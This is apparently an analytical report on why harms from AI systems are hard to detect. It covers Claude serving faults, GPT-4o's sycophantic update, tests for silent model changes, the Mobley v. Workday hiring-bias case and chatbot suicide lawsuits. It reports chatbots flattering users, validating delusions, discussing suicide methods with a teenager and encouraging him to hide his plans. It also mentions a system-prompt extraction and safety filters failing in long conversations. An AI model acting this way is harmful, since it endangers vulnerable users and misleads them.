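| Likeliest token dropped | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5), September 12 (Opus 3) | about 10 and 18 |

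The routing fix took until September 16 to reach all of Anthropic's own service, and until September 18 to reach Amazon's. Anthropic's public statements changed as it learned more. On September 9, it announced in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found and resolved two issues. Three days later it added that the second had also affected Opus 3.

### Why the complaints were hard to read

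Users started reporting worse answers in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, and began to investigate only in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent.

Such a fault can be hard to see in the overall complaint rate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users normally complain about 2% of answers, but about 6% of those from a misconfigured server. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall rate rises from 2% to 2.03%, which nobody would notice. At 16% it rises to 2.64%, which is noticeable but could also follow from a bad week or a popular post on social media. In both cases the wrong servers have three times the normal rate of complaints, so someone who could sort complaints by server would see the problem in the first days, given enough complaints.

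Anthropic had no clear way to connect online complaints with its own recent changes, so when complaints jumped on August 29, its engineers did not immediately suspect the load-balancing change made that day. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and many users saw nothing wrong. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as describing the result as "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

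Its automated tests did not help much either. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test that scores only the final result can miss a fault that makes the work slower or clumsier. The token bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, and Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that this kept them from examining the interactions they needed. A forum complaint that Claude has become stupid gives the engineers a date at best, while pressing the thumbs-down button or typing the bug-reporting command in Claude Code gives them the conversation. Most people would want to keep the privacy rule,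 so the practical remedy is to make deliberate reporting easy. Anthropic also promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening privacy, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service.

The fault in OpenAI's update was easier to spot. Everyone received the update within two days, the symptom was funny enough to share, and there was one obvious likely cause. If OpenAI had released the same model to 0.8% of users, complaints about flattery might have looked like ordinary grumbling from a few people.

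### What monitors miss

Software companies normally rely on automatic monitors to detect faults, for example by raising an alarm when too many requests fail. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares how well this works for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images, and for other services, using Microsoft's internal incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative-AI incidents and 13.7% of the others.

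"People" here includes Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so the figure doesn't measure users' complaints alone. Among the severe cases the team studied in depth, about half involved slow or failing service, and only 10.7% involved a decline in the quality of responses. The gap may have narrowed since, because 45.9% of the generative-AI services were still in development or preview at the time. Their monitors were mostly adapted from ones built for other software, and they raised false alarms 11% of the time, compared with 3.8% elsewhere.

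The number still matters, because an answer can be wrong while every machine appears healthy. Generative-AI incidents took an average of 1.12 time units to bring under control, against 0.65 for others (Microsoft does not disclose the unit), and incidents that people reported took longer than those that monitors caught. A monitor's alert often identifies the failing component and links to a repair guide, while a customer's complaint usually does neither, and engineers more often have to pass it between teams.

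*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites the 38.3% figure and argues that companies may be unable to detect some incidents with diffuse effects, and so depend entirely on reports from the people affected. People are least likely to report harms of this kind.

### A similar case in 2026

Anthropic had much the same experience again in the spring of 2026, as it describes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. This time the faults were in Claude Code and two related products, and they did not affect customers who used the models directly through the API, the interface that other companies' programs use.

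On March 4 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering, because long waits made the program look frozen, and told users about the change. Users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on April 7. An update on March 26 was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, which would save the user money. A bug deleted it again at every turn, so the model kept losing its record of why it was doing things. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. On April 16 it instructed the model, in the system prompt, to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more and to write even less between steps. Investigators later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed that the instruction had lowered performance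 by 3%. The company removed it on April 20.

The overlapping changes again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and the early complaints again resembled normal variation. Staff had been using the product, but two unrelated experiments hid the memory bug from them, so Anthropic said that more of its employees would use the exact version customers get. It also said that users had made the diagnosis possible by sending feedback or posting specific examples that engineers could reproduce.

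Anthropic gave the faulty code changes, with enough of the surrounding code for context, to its newer model, Opus 4.7, which found the memory bug. The older Opus 4.6 did not. Better automatic code review could catch some of these faults before release, but not ones like GPT-4o's flattery, which can't be seen in the code.

### Silent updates

A silent update is a change that a company makes to a hosted model, or to the software around it, without telling users. Companies routinely change prompts, move work to new chips and repair security holes, and most users would not want a notice for each change. But silent updates make it harder to find out what caused a harm.

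OpenAI, for instance, withdrew the flattering GPT-4o within a week. Someone who had received dangerous encouragement from ChatGPT on April 26, 2025, could not have reproduced it in May, and that failure would not have shown whether the complaint was true. One outsider did preserve some evidence. Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked the flattering version into revealing its system prompt and compared it with the prompt after the rollback. That comparison could reveal changes to the instructions but not changes made in training.

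The name of a model is not much help either. "GPT-4o" referred to at least six versions in a year, and during an A/B test two people can use the same name on the same day and get different models. "Claude Sonnet 4" referred to one trained model in August 2025, but the answers depended on which server handled the request. In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic had answered earlier complaints about declining quality by explaining that the model was a file that never changed, and that he saw nowhere that "drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He may have been right about that episode, but the faults of 2025 show that a model's behaviour can get worse while its file stays the same.

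Sometimes the developer's own managers don't know about a change. In 2025 users of the social network X received altered versions of the chatbot Grok on three occasions. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the altered system prompts and a bad update for the third.

Companies can also weaken a model on purpose without telling the person using it. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) described such restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which would still answer some requests, but less effectively. Anthropic disclosed the practice in the document that accompanied the release and estimated that it would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. The practice may have merit as a safeguard, but a user who gets a poor answer can't tell a fault from a restriction, and some of the resulting bug reports will be about behavior the company intended.

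### Testing whether a model has changed

Outsiders have tried to detect changes for themselves. In the best-known early attempt, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They reported that its accuracy in recognising prime numbers had fallen from about 98% to about 2%, and many people took this as proof that the model had got worse.

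Critics including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in the test was prime. A model that always answers "prime" gets full marks on such a test and one that always answers "not prime" gets zero, though neither can do the task. The later version had largely switched its default answer. The study also counted code as worse if it would not run exactly as the model had written it, and the June version had started to wrap its code in formatting marks. These changes in behaviour could break a customer's software, but they were poor evidence of a loss of ability. With composite numbers added, the study found a fall in accuracy from 84% to 51% between the two versions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) adds that OpenAI had openly labelled the two versions as different, so the study did not catch a silent change, and that the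 study's method needed thousands of questions. Another project that ran standard tests on five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Newer methods drop the question of whether the model is better or worse and ask only whether it is the same. Chauvin and colleagues use the probabilities that some services return along with each token. The services report them as logarithms, but the principle is the same. The test works like this:

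1. Send the model a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates. Repeat this several times.
2. Do the same later, or with another service that claims to run the same model.
3. Average the log probability of each candidate token in each batch, because the numbers wobble slightly from one request to the next even when nothing has changed.
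4. Take the difference between the two averages for each token, ignore the sign, and average these differences. Call the result S.
5. Mix all the replies together, split them at random into two new batches, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times.
6. Count how often a random split gives an S at least as large as the real one. If this hardly ever happens, the model has probably changed.

For example, suppose two tokens averaged −0.20 and −1.90 in the first batch and −0.35 and −1.60 in the second. The differences are 0.15 and 0.30, and their average, S, is 0.225. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits reach 0.225, the probability of a gap that large from chance variation is about 0.3%.

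In laboratory trials on altered copies of five open-weight models, the method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, an hourly check costs about 14 cents a year, against $146 and $332 for two older methods. The team then watched 189 live endpoints (addresses where a company serves a model) for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. When the team wrote to some of the companies, two replied that they could not share details and two did not answer, so nobody has confirmed what happened. The team flagged only very large jumps, so the suspicion is reasonable. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability. The company serving such a model is often not its developer, so the developer may not know about the changes either.

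The main weakness is that only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a popular gateway to many models, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the text, using prompts on which the model is almost exactly undecided between two tokens. The odds between two tokens are e^((z₁ − z₂)/T), where z₁ and z₂ are the model's scores for them and T is the temperature, a setting that controls randomness. When the scores are tied, the odds are even. If an update then raises one score by 0.01, the odds at a temperature of 1 move to 1.01 to 1, which would take an enormous number of samples to detect. At 0.001 they become about 22,000 to 1, so a model that used to alternate between two answers now almost always gives the same one.

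To find such prompts, the team sends random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. For most commercial services, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. For the later check, the team sends the same prompts again and compares the answers. This check costs about a thirtieth as much as the best earlier text-only method.

Some customers buy access through a reseller, or relay, which might secretly substitute a cheaper model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, test for this with five simple questions, such as asking for a random number or colour, because models differ in the answers they give most often. The auditor sends the relay 250 queries in all, compares its answers with those of a trusted source, and calculates for each question how likely such a difference would be by chance. A formula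 then combines the five results, giving most weight to the strongest. If one question gives a probability of 0.001 and the other four give unremarkable values between 0.4 and 0.7, the combined figure is still about 0.005. The method detected most substitutions among 16 models and cost less than five cents per audit in the four cases the team priced. But a relay that serves the right model with a different system prompt can also fail the test.

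Any of these tests could have missed the first Claude fault. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong servers, a batch of 24 test requests has an 82% chance of including none that do. Sticky routing makes the fault harder to catch, because one tester's requests may always go to the good servers. The log-probability test might also have missed the third fault, which affected how the software chose among the tokens after the model had scored them. The tests are better at showing that something changed around a certain date, which is useful to somebody investigating a harm, though the investigator still has to find out what changed.

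### Version records and change logs

Only the company that runs the model can supply that information reliably. A version record identifies the trained model, system prompt, settings, serving software and ideally the type of server that produced a particular answer. A change log lists what the company altered and when. If every answer had an identifier linked to its version record, users could include the identifier in their complaints, and engineers could compare complaint rates between versions. In the invented example above, they would see complaint rates of 6% on one kind of server and 2% on the rest.

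Driverless cars already have something close to this in NHTSA's crash form and recall reports. Chatbot companies mostly let customers who build products on their models choose between a dated version, which is supposed to stay the same, and a name that always points to the latest version. People who use the chatbot itself usually get the current version.

For serious harms, Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs and system documentation, including system prompts, and give them to investigators on request. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend recording changes made after release and who approved them, but warn that logging what users do raises privacy concerns. Recording only the version is much less intrusive because it does not include the conversation, so companies could do this for every answer and keep the text only where a user agrees or the law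 requires it.

After the 2026 faults, Anthropic built tools that make changes to its prompts easier to review and audit. It also said it would gradually release any change that might reduce intelligence, after a waiting period and wider tests. Releasing in stages makes it easier to trace a fault to the change that caused it, if the stages do not overlap as they did in both Anthropic cases.

A change log can only describe what the company thinks it changed. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle, so an honest entry written on April 24 would have described better use of feedback and memory without mentioning the flattery. Anthropic would probably not have listed the routine load-balancing adjustment that multiplied the first fault up to twentyfold. A log would still have been useful, because it would have given a date to compare with the jump in complaints.

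Keeping the old model would not always be enough to reproduce a harm. An investigator could rerun the flattering GPT-4o from a saved copy, if OpenAI kept one, but Claude's faults depended on particular chips, software and traffic, which are much harder to preserve. Even with all its own records and the engineers who wrote the code, Anthropic could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4, though it reversed the change there as a precaution.

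## Automated hiring: harm that no single applicant can see

People who got Thai characters in an English answer from Claude knew something had gone wrong. A rejected job applicant usually has no such clue. Most applications fail, employers rarely explain why, and applicants don't learn who else applied or whether software was involved. If a program marks down older applicants, each of them sees only an ordinary rejection.

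The best-known attempt to prove such a harm is *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit that Derek Mobley filed in federal court in California in February 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications.

### What Mobley noticed

Mobley is a Black man with a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He was in his forties when he lost a contract job at a computer company in 2017. *Millions of Résumés Never Make It Past the Bots* (Weber, 2025) reports that he applied for more than 100 jobs over the next few years and got a rejection or silence each time. He noticed that many of the employers used Workday's platform and that some rejections came in the middle of the night. "I knew it had to be automated," he told the Thomson Reuters Foundation (The Japan Times, 2023). He once applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and had a rejection by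 1:50.

Mobley alleged that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. The software could have inferred his race from his college and his age from his graduation in 1995. He believed the personality tests in some applications could reveal his anxiety and depression.

The 1:50 a.m. rejection email is decent evidence that no person read the application that night, but not evidence of bias. Employers can set "knockout questions", such as whether the applicant can work weekends, and the software rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the Employee Relations Law Journal, points out that the rejection may have come from a simple rule of this kind. In that case, the employer would have written the rule, and no trained model would be involved.

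### Why one rejection reveals so little

Suppose that employers select 12% of younger applicants for interview and 9% of equally qualified older ones. Out of 1,000 older applicants, they would reject 910, but they would have rejected 880 even at the younger group's rate. The other 30 missed an interview because of the disparity. All 910 receive the same email, so even a rejected older applicant who knew both rates could tell only that they had about a 3% chance of being one of the 30.

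A long run of rejections is more informative. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 people with a 9% chance of success per application would fail 100 times in a row, so Mobley's chances were probably much lower. He made roughly this argument to Weber, saying that a failure rate of 100% made no sense. But the run doesn't show why his chances were low. With a 2% chance per application, 13% of people would fail 100 times in a row, and a chance that low could come from a biased program, very popular jobs, a gap in employment or a job title that the software misread. He sent the same work history each time, so anything wrong with it would have counted against him repeatedly.

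### How many records it takes

US federal agencies have long used a rule of thumb called the four-fifths guideline. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection method puts the group at a disadvantage. In the example, 9% divided by 12% is 75%, which is below the threshold.

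The ratio alone doesn't show whether the gap could be chance. For that, an analyst compares the gap with its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in the difference between two groups' rates:

standard error = √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here p is the selection rate for everyone together, 10.5%, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups.

| Applicants in each group | Selected at 12% | Selected at 9% | Ratio | Standard error | Gap divided by standard error |
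|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24 | 18 | 0.75 | 3.1 points | 1.0 |
| 2,000 | 240 | 180 | 0.75 | 1.0 points | 3.1 |

If the two groups had equal chances, a gap of at least one standard error would turn up about a third of the time, and a gap of at least 3.1 standard errors about once in 500 times. The usual threshold is about two standard errors. When the rates are 12% and 9%, the gap reaches that threshold with a little over 800 applicants in each group.

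Pooling records from different employers can create a disparity that none of them caused. Suppose one employer selects 20% of all applicants and another selects 5%, and both ignore age. If 2,000 younger people split their applications evenly between the two, 250 are selected, or 12.5%. If 500 older people apply to the first employer and 1,500 to the second, 175 are selected, or 8.75%, which is 70% of the younger group's rate. A fair test therefore has to compare people who applied to the same employer, preferably for the same kind of job, and it needs thousands of records.

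### Whether the vendor is responsible

An applicant has one record, so only employers and vendors can run this test. But a vendor has little reason to run it if only its customers are liable for the result.

Workday argued that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination laws did not cover it. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024, partly because his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity, according to the law firm Proskauer (2024). He refiled with details of individual jobs. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) allowed his main claims to proceed.

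The surviving claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because Mobley had alleged no facts pointing to intent. She also agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, since Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. The complaint alleged that employers had let Workday decide whom to reject and whom to move towards an interview, a task they would normally do themselves.

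Lin compared this with a spreadsheet. If an employer used one to sort applicants by birth date and dropped everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in the choice. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, when the employers using it don't know. The lawyer acknowledged that a claim of intentional discrimination could succeed only if the employers knew. Lin reasoned that unless the vendor could be liable, it appeared that nobody would be.

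If her reading stands, vendors have a reason to look for bias in their customers' pooled results. It could also discourage them from looking, because a vendor that finds a disparity has produced evidence for the next plaintiff.

At this stage, a judge has to assume the plaintiff's allegations are true. Lin treated Mobley's 100 rejections as comparable to one employer rejecting 100 qualified people like him. That seems generous, since 100 people would have different work histories. The standard is reasonable for letting someone look for evidence, but it would be weak for deciding who is right.

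The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws, supported Mobley at this point. It later deleted the AI guidance it had cited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims, but the EEOC, the agency best placed to demand hiring records from many employers, is now unlikely to demand them for such claims.

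### Finding the people affected

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on the age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020, if three things were true:

- Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application.
- The result was not a recommendation to hire.
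- The employer received that result, or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, and that a notice could invite hundreds of millions of claims. Lin answered that allegations of widespread discrimination were no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

People join a collective action by opting in, but applicants could not know whether they met the conditions. The court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) therefore asked them only to list the employers they had applied to. An outside administrator checked each list against Workday's record of customers that had used its AI features, and told people whether they could join. The plaintiffs had to advertise on social media because the judge did not let them use Workday's platform. The notice had to warn people that employers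 they had applied to would learn their names, which is a deterrent for anyone still looking for work.

The deadline to join was March 7, 2026, according to Wiggins Childs (2026), one of the law firms that represent the plaintiffs. More than 15,000 people joined. They are a poor sample of the people affected, because they had to see the advertisement, remember where they had applied and accept the risk of being named.

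Records of the other applicants exist, but they are scattered. Workday stores its customers' applicant data and can identify the scores its software gave, if the customer consents. Its contracts forbid it to look at confidential personal data without a court order. Workday's lawyer could not tell the judge what information about age its customers collect, and suggested using graduation years instead. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued in its filings of November 10, 2026 that the data both sides had obtained contained no ages and that the plaintiffs' own expert had not analysed age. If that is right, nobody has yet run the test in the table on the collective action's central claim, more than three and a half years after Mobley sued.

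### Workday's position and the state of the case

Workday says the lawsuit has no merit. It says its software compares the skills on a résumé with those the employer asked for, then reports a strong, good, fair or low match. Employers choose whether to switch this on, and their recruiters decide whom to reject. The company told Weber, "There's no evidence that the technology results in harm to protected groups."

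Workday added in its November filings that the case concerns three features, which two companies built and trained on different data. One feature scores the match between a résumé and a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the job, and the third suggests past applicants to recruiters. One of the companies was HiredScore, which Workday acquired. Workday had already argued that HiredScore was a separate product with different algorithms, and Lin put off that question in July 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Workday may be right that one verdict can't fit all three features. But even if an applicant proved that a score from "Workday" was biased, it would still be unclear which model had produced it.

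Workday also argues that, for the overwhelming majority of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. That is partly because Workday's customers hold the records that the court's plan requires the plaintiffs to use as proof.

A third argument compares employers. The plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. Perrow found this kind of comparison missing from accident investigations, where nobody checked the plants that had not blown up. But individual accounts are too coarse to reveal a difference. At the rates in the example, someone who sent ten applications to each group would expect 9.1 rejections from employers using the biased software and 8.8 from the others.

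Lin has let most of the case proceed. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, she refused in June 2026 to dismiss claims under California law, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law. The plaintiffs are also asking her to certify nationwide classes of applicants for race, sex, age and disability discrimination. Workday opposes this and has asked her to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates against anyone.

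### New York City's bias audits

A lawsuit is a slow way to obtain pooled data, and New York City tried to make employers publish it. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, applies to automated tools that score or rank candidates and replace or substantially assist human decisions. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year by calculating selection rates and ratios like the 0.75 above, and they must publish a summary of the results. The law covers race and sex but not age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio.

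For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, about 5%. Thirteen employers had posted the notices meant to tell applicants about the tool. The investigators could not determine how many of the rest were breaking the law, because each employer judges for itself whether its tool "substantially" assists decisions. An employer can conclude, much as Workday argues in court, that its recruiters make the decisions, and so publish nothing.

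In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors also made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, and operators directed only three correctly.

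The department had received two complaints in two years, but that number is almost no evidence of how often the tools do harm. According to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by the blog 100percentbronx (2025), applicants are often unaware that AI is screening them, so they have no reason to complain. The department has agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, but better handling of calls will help only people who already suspect a problem.

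There is no publicly documented case in which a finding under Local Law 144 led the developer of a hiring model to change it. The law puts the duty on the employer, which publishes the audit summary on its website. Nobody has to send it to the vendor, or to the developer if the vendor built its tool on another firm's model. Some findings may have reached vendors privately, since a vendor can arrange an audit on behalf of its customers. Even then, engineers could tell from a ratio of 0.75 that a gap existed, but not whether it came from the model, the employer's settings or the mix of people who applied.

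## Chatbots, delusion and suicide: harms whose cause is disputed

A family that opens a dead relative's chatbot account may find thousands of dated messages, whereas a rejected job applicant has almost no record of what the software did. The family may still not know whether the chatbot contributed to the death, because suicidal thoughts and delusions often develop over months, mostly in private, and usually have several causes. The person who could best describe the harm may have died or may still believe the delusion.

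### The Garcia case

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Orlando, Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For most of the previous year he had used Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play invented or borrowed characters. His parents had noticed that he was withdrawing and sent him to a therapist. But his mother, Megan Garcia, has said she learned how much the app mattered to him only after his death, when police looked at his phone. He had formed a romantic attachment to a bot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. He had told it about his suicidal thoughts, and in his last messages he wrote of coming home to it, and the bot encouraged him to.

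Garcia sued in October 2024, almost eight months after the death. The same day, Character.AI announced new protections, including a message that refers people to a suicide hotline when they write about self-harm. The company argued in court that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's output as speech. The judge rejected that argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

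The company made a bigger change in November 2025, when it stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. Other families, regulators and members of Congress were also pressing it by then, so the change can't be credited to Garcia's suit alone. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. They did not publish the terms, and no jury heard the evidence.

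### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents searched his devices and found the conversations. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) says the chatbot's role would have stayed hidden forever without that search.

According to the complaint, Adam told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts and sent it photographs of his injuries. The chatbot often suggested that he get help, then continued the conversation and answered his questions about methods. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plan and stop him, it urged him not to leave the evidence out.

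The family's lawyers counted 213 times that Adam mentioned suicide and 1,275 times that ChatGPT did. They also report that OpenAI's moderation tool, which estimates how likely it is that a message concerns self-harm, flagged 377 messages, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. But a photograph of his preparations, which he sent on his last night, scored 0%. The previous four months of messages would have made its meaning obvious, but a tool that judges each item separately can miss it.

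The complaint presents these scores as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time. But the family sued before it could demand internal documents, and OpenAI offers the same tool to outside programmers, so the lawyers may have run the messages through it afterwards. If so, the scores show what OpenAI could have detected. The family needs discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant records, to learn what OpenAI's staff or systems did notice.

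OpenAI's single-question safety tests also missed failures that appeared in longer conversations. The complaint cites figures that OpenAI published in August 2025 with a newer model, GPT-5. On requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had a safety score of 100% when testers asked a single question and 73.5% when the conversation ran for several rounds. Adam and the chatbot were eventually exchanging more than 650 messages a day.

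Adam's parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls about a month later. It formally answered the suit in November. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), its main arguments were that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it, and that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that OpenAI also blamed misuse of the product. The flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025 can't explain Adam's conversations, because OpenAI released it 13 days after he died.

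### What the messages can settle

Both accounts of the log could be accurate. A chatbot can refer someone to a hotline 100 times and give him dangerous help in the same conversations, and the complaint describes that pattern. OpenAI cites Adam's long history of suicidal thoughts to argue that something else caused his death. His parents could answer that someone with such a history is the kind of person a bad reply might push to suicide. Their complaint calls the chatbot's design a "substantial factor" in his death, which allows for other causes. Such claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

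The log can't show what Adam would have done if the chatbot had ended the conversation, or if he had never used it. But engineers can find a fault without knowing that. A chatbot that discusses suicide methods with a boy who has said he intends to die is faulty whether or not its answer changed what he did. Causation matters more for decisions that involve a trade-off, such as whether to remove chatbots' memory of earlier conversations, a feature many people find useful.

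Delusions are harder to trace to a chatbot, because people may have become psychotic before they started using it. People with delusions are also unlikely to complain about a program that agrees with them. In August 2025 a former technology worker named Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes two lawsuits over the deaths. His estate says that ChatGPT validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. The bank acting for her estate says that the chatbot convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose".

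### What a hosted developer can see

OpenAI can look for signs of harm in its own records without waiting for a bereaved family to contact it. Because it hosts ChatGPT, it has the text of conversations that users have not deleted, the times of the messages and, if the memory feature is on, notes about the user. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people showed signs of serious distress.

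| Sign in the conversations | Share of weekly users | Number, if 800 million people use ChatGPT each week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

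Some users fall into more than one row. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* was among the articles that converted the first two percentages into numbers of users.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each kind of distress, checked them with clinicians, and used them to detect such conversations in real use. It calls the results initial and warns that small differences in method can change them a lot. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 users, 100 write about planning suicide in a given week, and a detector catches 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, that adds 70 false alarms, for a total of 150 people, or 0.15%. With a false-alarm rate of 0.14%, the total would be 220, or 0.22%, for the same users. OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real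 cases. It also warns that later measurements may not be comparable, which will make it hard to tell whether users' distress is rising.

OpenAI used the same guides to judge ChatGPT's answers. It estimates that, in conversations about suicide, an update to GPT-5 gave 65% fewer answers that fell short of its standards than the version of August 15, 2025. Clinicians who rated 630 answers to hard questions about suicide found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. Across the three kinds of distress, two clinicians gave the same verdict on an answer between 71% and 77% of the time. These figures measure whether the answers were good by OpenAI's definition, not whether fewer people came to harm.

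A developer may see a problem in its logs, or hear about it directly, and still not respond. Tech Observer reports that Paul Hebert, who is suing OpenAI over psychological harm, alleges that it did not respond to four suicide notifications in 2025. In another case, according to *Artificial Intelligence* by Edelson, the Raines' law firm, OpenAI's systems flagged a man's conversations about weapons and closed his account, but a human reviewer restored it. The firm says that he used ChatGPT to stalk his former girlfriend, and that OpenAI promised to act on her report but never followed up. These allegations have not yet been tested at trial. In a third case, over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the user planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

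### What happened after the last message

When a distressed user stops writing to a chatbot, the developer usually can't tell why. The user may have recovered, died, lost interest or switched to another chatbot.

The signs in the logs are also far more common than the deaths. The suicide rate in the United States is about 14 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 112,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year, or roughly 2,150 a week, even if the chatbot contributed to none of the deaths. The real number is probably lower, since the world average is lower than the American one. But even if all 2,150 had been among the 1.2 million people who wrote about suicidal plans that week, more than 99.8% of those people would have survived the week.

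A developer would therefore expect many users to die by suicide after confiding in its chatbot, even if the chatbot did not raise their risk. Finding more logs of these conversations would not show whether chatbots cause suicides. If chatbots raised the risk by 10%, they would cause about 11,000 extra deaths a year on these assumptions, but developers could not detect this increase from the logs.

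### The size of study needed

To detect a 10% rise, researchers would have to compare deaths among users with deaths among similar people who did not use a chatbot. The approximate number of people needed in each group is

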